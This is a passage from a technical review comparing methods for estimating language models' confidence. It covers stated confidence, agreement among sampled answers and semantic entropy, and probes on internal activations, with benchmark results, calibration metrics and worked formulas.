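Xiong and colleagues were much less positive. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight question sets covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic problems, law and ethics. When they simply asked for an answer and a confidence, average ECE ranged from 0.180 for GPT-4 to 0.520 for GPT-3, and average AUROC from 0.627 down to 0.513. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In a separate comparison on GPT-3, which provided logprobs, AUROC was 0.522 for stated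 confidence and 0.605 for token confidence.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than a baseline, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good enough to rely on. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence has a calibration error of 0.350, which is better than the baseline's 0.445, but a score that is off by 35 percentage points on average is too inaccurate to rely on.

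The tasks differed too. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and left reasoning as an open question. Xiong and colleagues included maths problems. GPT-3.5 got only 28% of these right when it answered without working through them first, and its ECE was 0.66. Xiong and colleagues' headline figures also come from the plain prompt, while Tian and colleagues got many of their best results by asking for several guesses. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, its ECE on law questions fell from 0.44 to 0.167, which is consistent with Tian and colleagues' results.

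Finally, the papers measured discrimination differently. Tian and colleagues report the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. They rank answers by confidence, find the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and average the results. If a model's confidence is random, its score on this measure is about equal to its accuracy. A model that gets 90% of trivia questions right would therefore score about 0.90 even if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, though its AUROC would be 0.5. So the poor AUROCs that Xiong and colleagues report don't contradict anything that Tian and colleagues measured.

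A prompt can improve a model's ECE while lowering its AUROC, a drop that ECE alone would not show. When GPT-3.5 worked through the maths problems before answering, its accuracy rose from 28% to 80.3% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE improved because accuracy rose closer to the model's stated confidence, which hardly changed.

### Scores for recent models

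*ConfidenceBench* ranks 15 models by the Brier score of their stated confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

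The best scores are better than a model could get by stating the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, so it must have stated higher confidence, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

*ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, for an average penalty of 0.1875. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. Those models' scores and rankings therefore partly depend on how they handle copyright.

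A harder and better-known test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, prompted models to reason, give a final answer and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer science proofs that uses the same measure, writes it as

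$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for ECE, with $N$ for the number of answers and $K$ for the number of bins. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. If two bins with the same number of answers have gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, ECE is 0.30 and the RMS error is 0.36, so the RMS error can't be compared directly with an ECE from another study.

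The bins differ as well. The code printed in *AssertBench* (2025) for this kind of error sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of 50. A model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but this code would still give it an error of about 0.07 because accuracy varies by chance between groups.

When the benchmark came out, eight models had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73% and 89%. Newer models do better on both. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results from Scale AI, the company that runs the leaderboard, for 1 May 2026:

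| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |

Accuracy has kept rising since then. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, lists a top score of 60.6% on a version called Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond). Another version is continually updated, and its September 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Scores on these versions aren't comparable with those in the table.

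Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, so it probably explains part of the fall in calibration error, but it doesn't explain all the differences between models. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard included one model with 21.6% accuracy and a 72% calibration error, and another with 20.3% accuracy and a 34% calibration error.

The organisers' choice of questions also makes models look overconfident, because they kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose one of those models was 80% sure of its answers to 100 candidate questions and got 80 right. The filter would remove those 80, leaving 20 questions on which the model was 80% confident and always wrong. The effect should be strongest for the models used as filters and for others that make similar mistakes.

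Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shares first place on *ConfidenceBench* but has the highest calibration error in the May table. The two tests use different questions, prompts and measures, so neither result is wrong, but neither shows how well calibrated the model is in general.

Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign that a model hallucinates, meaning that it makes up answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model would have no calibration error if it always answered wrongly and always stated 0% confidence.

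### What the scale does to the number

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly use a few of the 101 whole numbers available. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six main models on knowledge questions, maths problems and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

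Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured metacognitive efficiency, a concept from psychology for how well people judge their own answers, given how well they do the task. The calculation starts by choosing a cut-off, such as 0.9, above which confidence counts as high. If $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence and $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

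$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Equal shares give 0, because confidence then doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′, which measures performance on the task itself. If d′ is 1.25, the M-ratio in this example is 0.8.

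Psychologists calculate d′ from the answers people give. Dai and Wang calculate it from the confidence scores, used again with a different cut-off, so their M-ratio may correct for task difficulty less well than it would in psychology. The M-ratio is also a measure of discrimination, not calibration.

Every model had a higher M-ratio with a confidence scale of 0 to 20 than with one of 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89 and Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.68. Dai and Wang checked two models at three sampling temperatures and found the same gain at each. A scale of 0 to 5 was worse than both, presumably because it is too coarse.

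The six main models ranked in the same order on every scale that started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so choosing a different one of these scales would not have changed how the models compared. The order did change when Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100. The models' answers still clustered near the top of the scale, every M-ratio fell, and Qwen3-235B dropped from third place to fifth.

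### Assessment or habit

The main objection to stated confidence is that a model may have learned how people report confidence without learning to judge its own answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that imitating human writing would produce values such as 90% and 95%. Good calibration doesn't rule this out. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't be used to identify the wrong answers.

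Training a model to be calibrated can produce the same result. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B with the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term penalizes each answer by its contribution to the Brier score. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model moved between a few habitual values until the average was about right.

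Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that training pushes the model towards or away from a confidence value at most in proportion to how often the model already states it, so training hardly affects values that the model almost never states. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, even though many of its answers were wrong. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

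A model can also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and that its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A score based on first-token probabilities reached 0.701, and probes reached 0.619 to 0.837. Stated confidence can therefore score poorly because the model reports its information badly rather than because it lacks the information.

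Several results suggest that stated confidence is more than a habit. Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ from people's, so copying human confidence would not have worked. They also fitted a simple model to features such as the number of digits, to check whether GPT-3 had merely learned that long numbers are hard. GPT-3's stated confidence had a clearly better Brier score than the simple model on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177), but a barely better one on problems with many right answers (0.290 against 0.297).

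In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.274 when told it was "confident" and 0.281 when told it was "cautious". This small difference suggests that stated confidence doesn't simply follow the tone of the prompt, although a model that stated similar confidence out of habit could produce the same result. *ConfidenceBench* provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of values there and was right more often when it stated higher confidence.

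Training can also teach a small model to state informative confidence levels. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma on trivia questions with confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The planned experiment failed because it left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. An unplanned second attempt with all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the same targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from the link between confidence and correctness, not practice with the format. But the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and it stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%, which is useful for sorting answers but still leaves a calibration gap of about 18 points.

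Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a way to get a wider range of stated confidence values. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model on confidence targets halfway between its success rate on the question and the score for the particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 60% of its attempts, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average across attempts is still 0.6. They also balance the training examples so that the model sees every target equally often. Adding this step to five reinforcement-learning methods improved calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. If one provider trains its model this way and another doesn't, the first model will probably look better calibrated by stated confidence, even if the two models have equally good information about their own mistakes.

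## The case for agreement among repeated answers

Sample agreement depends on a model's answers, not on what it writes about its own reliability. A model that writes "95%" after every answer may still give five different answers to the same question, and an evaluator can count them. Like stated confidence, sample agreement requires only the model's text output, but it also works on base models that don't produce a usable percentage when asked.

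Agreement also captures uncertainty that token confidence misses when a model reasons before answering. In the earlier example where 60% of runs ended in 42, the final token had a probability of about 0.99, but an evaluator who samples whole responses and counts the final answers gets a confidence of about 0.60. The evaluator can also group answers by meaning before counting, so that different wordings of the same answer are counted together.

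### From ten answers to a score

Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. Seven are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne. Sample agreement is the share of answers in the largest group, here 7/10 = 0.7.

Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

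The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if all ten differ. It can also differ between questions with the same agreement. A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.61, and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.94.

Entropy isn't a probability, so it has no ECE or Brier score unless it is mapped to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually report its AUROC, treating low entropy as high confidence, so their results are mostly about discrimination rather than calibration.

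Xiong and colleagues also tried varying the question between samples, by paraphrasing it or adding a misleading hint, reasoning that a confident model will keep its answer. In another version, they weighted each answer by its stated confidence. If the seven Canberra answers each had a stated confidence of 90% and the other three had 60%, the score would be 6.3 / (6.3 + 1.8) = 0.78 instead of 0.70. Sampling improved AUROC, but no variant was consistently best.

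### Early results and a newer test

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question, as judged by a small language model trained to detect implication. They then added up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group and calculated the entropy over the groups. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over strings is 0.94 and the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

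The experiments used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters and about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Each model gave ten sampled answers per question. With the largest model, AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on TriviaQA that count provided most of the information.

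Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, published in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers tested six open models on five question sets, with 400 questions from each. Averaged over the 30 combinations, AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a simple probe.

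A version that used only the counts, as in the Canberra example, did about as well as the one with token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used the count version on GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time. They checked 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people, and semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

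A small test on a newer model and harder questions gave less clear results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared methods on GPT-4.1 mini with 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sample agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. The error rate among the kept answers, averaged over cut-offs, was 0.30 with stated confidence and 0.44 with agreement. With only 50 questions, these differences are within the margin of error. On 50 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the researchers could read a stated confidence in only three cases, and every method did poorly.

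### One response, the majority answer or the question

Token confidence and stated confidence usually describe one response. Sample agreement describes a set of responses, so it isn't obvious what to compare it with. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two targets. Response-level calibration compares confidence with whether one particular response is right. Question-level calibration, which they call capability calibration, compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question:

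$$\mu(x) = \Pr(\text{a sampled response to } x \text{ is right})$$

They estimated $\mu$ by grading 100 responses to each question. They also proved that, for any confidence score fixed before the response is drawn, the two Brier scores differ by the variance of correctness:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{response}}] = \mathrm{Brier}_{\text{question}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

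If a model gets a question right in 60% of runs and its confidence is 0.6, its question-level Brier score is 0. Its expected response-level score is 0.24, because each response is scored as either right or wrong. If two models' confidence always equals their success rates, the one whose correctness varies more between runs will therefore have a worse response-level score.

The majority answer is a third possible target. Suppose a model faces questions with two possible answers and gets each question right in 70% of runs. With ten samples per question and ties broken at random, the majority answer is right about 90% of the time, but average agreement is about 0.71. Agreement is close to calibrated for the model's accuracy across runs on a question, but underconfident by about 0.19 for the majority answer.

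Agreement matches a model's accuracy on a question when the majority answer is right, but overstates it when the majority answer is wrong. If a model repeatedly asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 20% of the time, its agreement and accuracy are both 0.7. If the right answer had been Sydney, its agreement would still be 0.7, but its accuracy would be 0.2.

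Xiong and colleagues' formula for agreement scores a particular answer by how many samples match it. "Sydney" would get 0.2, not 0.7, whereas semantic entropy would give "Sydney" and "Canberra" the same score. Comparing agreement with stated confidence therefore requires grading the same answer under both methods, because otherwise the accuracy may change along with the confidence.

### Wrong answers that agree

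Agreement can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as consistent when 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer all meant the same thing and were all wrong. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's mistakes, and agreement could look worse in a stronger model for that reason alone.

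Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. This almost follows from the definition, since a right answer can't have more agreement than a wrong answer that comes up every time. Other methods kept some of their accuracy, which is more informative. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on the consistent errors, and probes trained on the same question set had 0.75 to 0.86. A second model may also help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

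Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why a model's repeated answers agree when they are wrong. Their data came from GPT-4.1 models, with several runs per question and 50 samples per run. For each run, they used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model was right and which wrong answers it tended to give. They then simulated independent samples from those estimates. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

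On multiple-choice questions, most agreement on a wrong answer seems to reflect a stable preference for that option. More samples would measure the preference more precisely but wouldn't show that the answer is wrong. Agreement still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 on the GPT-4.1 data.

Yang and colleagues show that adding samples has limits. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on a verified version of SimpleQA, going from 5 samples to 20 improved the question-level Brier score of agreement from 0.161 to 0.114. But the model was right only 1.9% of the time, so a constant confidence of 2% would have scored below 0.02. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the extra samples worsened the score from 0.127 to 0.141.

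### Temperature, grouping and cost

Agreement depends on the sampling temperature. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the first has a probability of 0.91 at temperature 0.5 and 0.52 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same answer every time, so agreement is 1.0 on every question and ECE equals the error rate.

Temperature affects accuracy much less than it affects agreement. Yang and colleagues found that Olmo's accuracy on TriviaQA was 48.8% at temperature 0.6 and 49.6% at 0.15. Lowering the temperature should therefore raise agreement with almost no gain in accuracy, which makes an overconfident model look worse calibrated. The developers of the three models in that study recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, so an evaluator who follows their recommendations samples the models at different temperatures. Some APIs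 fix the temperature, so evaluators can't always use the same one for every model.

Discrimination may be less sensitive to how the answers are sampled. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at temperature 0.5, where the answers were varied enough to reveal uncertainty but still fairly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

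The score also depends on the model that groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generations by hand, and their grouping model was right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA. But whether two answers are the same can be a matter of judgment. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the exact date while others gave only the year. Their grouping model treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. If a grouping model split the seven Canberra answers into groups of four and three, agreement would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28. A model that varies its wording more could lose more agreement this way than one that repeats the same wording.

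Sampling repeated answers takes extra computation. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, taking four samples from Qwen3-32B took 4 times as much computation as asking for one label, while asking for a stated confidence took 1.7 times as much. With reasoning switched on, stated confidence took only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much, because the model reasoned once and added a number, while four samples required reasoning four times.

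### Few samples and the interpolation rule

Researchers often keep the number of samples small to save money, which makes the scores coarse. With four samples, the largest group of matching answers can only have a share of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Even with ten samples, the measured share of an answer that the model gives 70% of the time has a standard error of about 0.14.

The same paper, published at the 2026 ACL conference, shows that coarse scores can reverse a ranking of methods because of a detail of the metric, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). An evaluator rejects the answers with the lowest confidence, calculates the accuracy of the rest, and repeats this for every cut-off. The area under the resulting curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. By convention, accuracy is 1.0 when every answer has been rejected.

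If many answers share a score, only a few cut-offs exist, and the evaluator has to decide how to fill the gaps between them. Suppose four samples agree completely on 80 of 100 questions, and 60 of those answers are right. On the other 20 questions, 8 answers are right. The curve has three points:

| Share rejected | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 (by convention) |

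Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines and gives an area of 0.843. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next real cut-off and gives 0.736. Nearly all the difference comes from the line between accuracies of 0.75 and 1.00. At a rejection rate of 60%, that line gives an accuracy of 0.875. But the 80 answers remaining at the 0.75 point all have the same score, so the evaluator would have to choose half of them at random to reach that rate, and accuracy would stay at about 0.75.

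For Qwen3-32B, averaged over four text-classification sets, the rule determined whether sample agreement came first or last:

| Method | AUARC, linear (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement, four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
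| Token confidence | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Token confidence kept the same score because it has so many distinct values that it leaves no large gaps to fill. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where token confidence was unavailable, agreement fell from first to last of four methods. Several earlier studies had used the linear rule, probably because scikit-learn, a popular software library, has a general function that calculates area by joining points with straight lines, but no function specifically for AUARC.

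The stepwise result is more believable. Random confidence scores had a stepwise AUARC of 0.652, not far below agreement's 0.683, and agreement's AUROC was only 0.573. But agreement had little chance of doing well in this test. It was measured from only four samples, and the answers were fixed class labels, so grouping them by meaning could not help.

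## The case for trained probes on internal activations

A probe needs only one run of the model on each question, while sample agreement needs many. Some probes need only the part of that run in which the model reads the question. The model computes thousands of activations at every token, and these can contain information about whether an answer is right that doesn't show up in the text or the token probabilities. Yang and colleagues point out that using a fitted probe takes less compute than generating one more token.

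Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared probes with stated confidence in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They took the activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning, and trained the probes only on TriviaQA. The probes had better ECE, AUROC and Brier scores for both models on all four question sets. These are the ECE results for Qwen:

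| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Discrimination improved as well. On EntityQuestions, AUROC was 0.812 for stated confidence and 0.913 for the probe.

A model can also learn to state a probe's confidence scores. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in Qwen's own responses with the probe's scores and fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses. The resulting model had an average ECE of 0.113 on the three datasets other than TriviaQA, compared with 0.542 for the original.

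### Building a probe

Researchers first have the model answer a set of questions, and label each answer as right or wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists three sources for the labels: reference answers, a second model acting as judge, and repeated samples from the model itself. The researchers then save the activations from one layer at one token. Activations from the end of the question can only help predict whether the model will be right, while those from after the answer can also reflect what the model wrote.

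The probe is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of saved activations, the confidence is

$$c = \sigma(w^\top h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Each activation has a weight in $w$, and $b$ is a constant. With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and $b = 0.1$, the sum is $1.0 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8$ and the confidence is 0.69. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize

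$$L = -\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1 - z_i)\ln(1 - c_i)\bigr]$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers choose the layer and other settings on a validation set, test the probe on held-out questions from the same source, and then test it on a different set.

More complicated classifiers don't seem to help much. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes did better than non-linear ones, and Yang and colleagues found no difference between linear probes and small neural networks.

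Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, did the same for questions it got wrong, and scored each new question by how far its activations lay along the line between the two averages. That score isn't a probability, so they report only AUROC. Many other probe studies also measure only discrimination, not calibration.

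### Three early versions

Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer, before the model proposes one. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target. Unlike most later researchers, they fine-tuned the whole model along with the classifier. The 52-billion-parameter version, trained on TriviaQA, was well calibrated on that dataset's questions and had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151.

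Its scores were less reliable on other tasks. On the word-completion test LAMBADA, the classifier gave low scores to nearly everything. Its AUROC was 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50% confidence. When Kadavath and colleagues added LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python problems to the training data, AUROC on LAMBADA rose to 0.853 and the Brier score fell to 0.108. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

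Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations. They used 6,084 statements on six topics and always tested the network on a topic left out of training. With activations from the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When OPT was shown a few labeled examples and asked to judge the statements itself, its accuracy was about 54%.

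The network did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Using the activations from layer 28, it classified 64% correctly when it counted any score above 0.5 as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a cut-off of 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. The scores still helped separate true sentences from false ones but were too high to use as probabilities. *TriLens* (2026) retested the method on four benchmarks and found an average AUROC of 0.778 when training and test questions came from the same benchmark and 0.678 when they came from different ones. Its own probe, which uses entropy measurements from the model's layers, reached 0.907 and 0.848.

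Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes without correctness labels. They sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated their semantic entropy, and trained a logistic regression to predict from a single answer's activations whether that entropy was high or low. On familiar tasks, these probes were about as good at detecting wrong answers as probes trained on correctness. On new tasks, their AUROC was 2.2 to 10.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The probes didn't perform as well as sampling ten answers each time, which takes about ten times as much computation.

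*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, using labels from the model's assessments of its own answers. Kossen and colleagues may be right that a model's uncertainty is easier to detect in its activations than the correctness of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model. But a semantic entropy probe gives the probability that entropy is high, so it needs recalibration before anyone can calculate its ECE as a confidence score.

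### Moving to new questions

In newer tests, probes also often transferred between sets of factual questions, but much less reliably from facts to reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA for six models, using only the activations at the end of the question. On questions asking which country a city is in, the probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, against 0.50 to 0.76 for stated confidence. On the GSM8K maths problems, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.60, and stated confidence did no better. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found a sharper drop for classifiers based on selected neurons in five models, from an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 across areas.

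A probe's probability scale can fail even when its ranking transfers. Xi and colleagues saw this when they moved their TriviaQA probes to a set of maths problems. Yang and colleagues' results show how much it could affect a comparison between models. They fitted probes for three models on several training sets and tested them all on GSM8K. These are the question-level Brier scores:

| Probe training set | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
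|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| TriviaQA | 0.138 | 0.241 | 0.027 |
| GPQA | 0.343 | 0.301 | 0.033 |
| SimpleQA | 0.534 | 0.437 | 0.853 |

gpt-oss-20b looks far better calibrated than the other two models with probes trained on TriviaQA, but far worse with probes trained on SimpleQA. It got only 3.9% of the SimpleQA test questions right, so the probe probably learned to give low scores and kept giving them on GSM8K, where the model got 95.8% of the problems right. A constant confidence of 3.9% would score at least 0.84 on GSM8K. Olmo and Qwen also swap ranks between the TriviaQA and GPQA rows.

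A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Azaria and Mitchell's probe for Llama 2 was 83% accurate with the middle layer and 71% with the last. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also found that probes on middle layers held up better on new data. Its probes used 1,800 training examples, and two or four times as many helped slightly on similar questions and less consistently on new ones.

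Some probes need even less data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results with as few as 160 examples, and with 2,560 they matched the results from their full training set of 48,540. But a small set isn't always enough. Yang and colleagues had only 348 training questions for GPQA, and Qwen3-8B's probe scores had a rank correlation of −0.01 with its success rates on the test questions.

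### What a good score shows

Good calibration on familiar questions is partly built into the method. At the minimum of the training loss, its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i (c_i - z_i) = 0$$

A probe's average confidence on its training answers equals the model's accuracy on them. If the test questions are similar, its average confidence will also be close to the model's accuracy on those, even if the activations contain no useful information. A model's stated confidence has no such guarantee, so when a probe has a lower ECE than stated confidence, the difference may partly reflect the probe's training on correctness labels.

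This doesn't explain all of Xi and colleagues' results. A probe that had learned only Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA, about 73%, would have had an ECE of 0.46 on EntityQuestions, where accuracy was 26.7%. The actual probe's ECE was 0.014, so it must have detected that these questions were harder for the model.

The probes seem to have mainly identified which questions the model could answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

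A probe can detect a model's errors without using that model's own activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations and on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On full test sets, the model's own activations gave no advantage in maths and only a small one over text embeddings on factual questions. *Grounding Probes* (2026) looked for errors using only the activations of an observer model that didn't write the answers. Its probes had AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on a question-answering set they weren't trained on, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

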